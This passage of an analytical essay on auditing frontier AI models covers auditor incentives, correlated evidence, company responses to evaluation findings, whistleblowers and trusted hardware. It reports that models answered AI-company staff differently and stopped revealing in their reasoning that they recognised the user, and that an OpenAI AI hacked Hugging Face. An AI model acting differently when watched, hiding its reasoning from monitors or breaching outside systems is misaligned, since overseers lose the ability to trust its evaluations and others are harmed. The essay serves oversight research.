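| Government institute | Voluntary in the US, a legal power in the EU | Good, but exposed to politics | High in Britain, varies elsewhere | Political embarrassment |
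| Rival developer | Little so far | Mixed, because of shared interests | Very high | Loss of reputation |
| Foreign rival state | None known | Strong, but may be hostile | Varies | Diplomatic |
| The public | Answers only | Strong | Very uneven | Usually none |

None of these groups has a deposit that it would lose automatically. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, with government-approved standards, to oversee AI auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. Their model is the US board that inspects financial auditors. Losing accreditation would be a serious penalty for a firm that only audits AI. But someone would first have to show that the firm's statement was false, which is much harder than showing that a blockchain validator signed two conflicting blocks.

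### Several auditors with one source

Hiring more auditors helps only if they don't all depend on the same evidence. If five verifiers had relied on the hacked servers that gave false data to KelpDAO's single verifier, all five would probably have signed.

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw. There is a probability $s$ that the interface the developer gives to auditors hides it, for example because a safer model is answering. If the interface is genuine, each auditor independently misses the flaw with probability $m$. The chance that all $n$ auditors miss it is

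$$s + (1-s)\,m^n$$

If auditors share an interface that has a 5% chance of hiding the flaw ($s = 0.05$), and each has a 10% chance of missing the flaw when it is visible ($m = 0.1$), one auditor misses it 14.5% of the time and three all miss it 5.1% of the time. Ten auditors are barely better than three, because they all miss the flaw whenever the interface hides it, so the chance can't fall below 5%. If three auditors instead had their own sources of evidence, each with a separate 5% chance of being false, all three would miss the flaw only 0.3% of the time.

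This can happen without bad intentions. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers switched to weaker models when their systems were overloaded and didn't tell the evaluators, who had few ways to notice. They suggest that auditors at the second level compare the model they tested with the one customers use. At the highest level, they call for several teams "with no shared dependencies". One team might examine the weights on its own computers, another might use anonymous customer accounts, and a third might rely on network taps.

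The model itself can also be a shared source of error. In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce reported that leading models behaved differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to. They tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user. If a model recognises auditors in this way, all of them could get the same unrepresentative answers, even through a genuine interface.

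Chiodo proposes sampling the model when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt has doubts about checking random samples of ordinary use, because they don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

### What companies do with the findings

If enough validators refuse to sign a block, it isn't added to the chain, but an AI developer can usually release a model whatever an evaluator has found.

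In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study of what happens after outsiders find a problem. The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations had published since March 2023. Of these, 211 were unfavourable results about a specific model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. The researchers classified 179 as significant risks. For 154 of them (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model.

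Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% would include any problems that companies fixed quietly, because the researchers counted a response only if the company publicly linked it to the finding. Developers fixed some of the problems that the British and US institutes found before release. But if companies don't disclose their repairs, outsiders have no more reason to believe a problem is gone than that it remains. The Belfer Center researchers conclude that formal rules for responding to findings and checking the repairs, like those for food, drugs and transport, could make companies respond more consistently.

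### Inspection, lawsuits and whistleblowers

Some critics would put much less effort into proofs. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. An interview can reveal things that a proof about the records would not, such as that managers overruled a safety team or that a training run never appeared in the official records.

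OpenAI's recent history supports this view. According to Duball, The New York Times, which had seen company emails, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its AI hacked Hugging Face, the model hub. Even if OpenAI had proved every training step and every answer during those months, the proofs would not have contained the staff's warnings.

Lawsuits can also expose internal records, and they give a company a financial reason to be careful even if no outsider understands its model. The plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident argue that the AI's autonomy is not a sufficient defence. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre at Harvard, believes that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies can reduce the risks. But lawsuits generally begin after the harm, and Duball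 notes that it is hard to assess who is liable without concrete rules.

SB 53 extends protections for whistleblowers, and Brundage and colleagues include bounties for them in their highest level of audit. They concede that financial auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, and conclude that AI audits should either state openly that they don't cover some kinds of deception or require unusually deep access and heavy penalties. An employee who knows about the deception may be able to expose it far more cheaply than such an audit could.

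Giving auditors deep access increases the risk of theft. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and every outside team with a copy of the weights is another target. A company can reduce this risk by making auditors work on its premises with its equipment. But then the company controls the machines that supply the evidence, so all the auditors again depend on one source.

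Trusted hardware might protect both the company and the evaluator. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested a system that uses protected areas on NVIDIA chips to keep the model secret from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests secret from the company. As of January 2026, they had tried it only on small systems that customers don't use.

Proofs and whistleblowers can also support each other. Suppose an employee leaks a test report that the company says is a forgery. If the company had put a hash of every test report in a public log, anyone could show that the leaked copy was genuine by hashing it and finding the same hash in the log. If the company had left this report out, the hash wouldn't be there, and investigators would have to question the people who ran the test.
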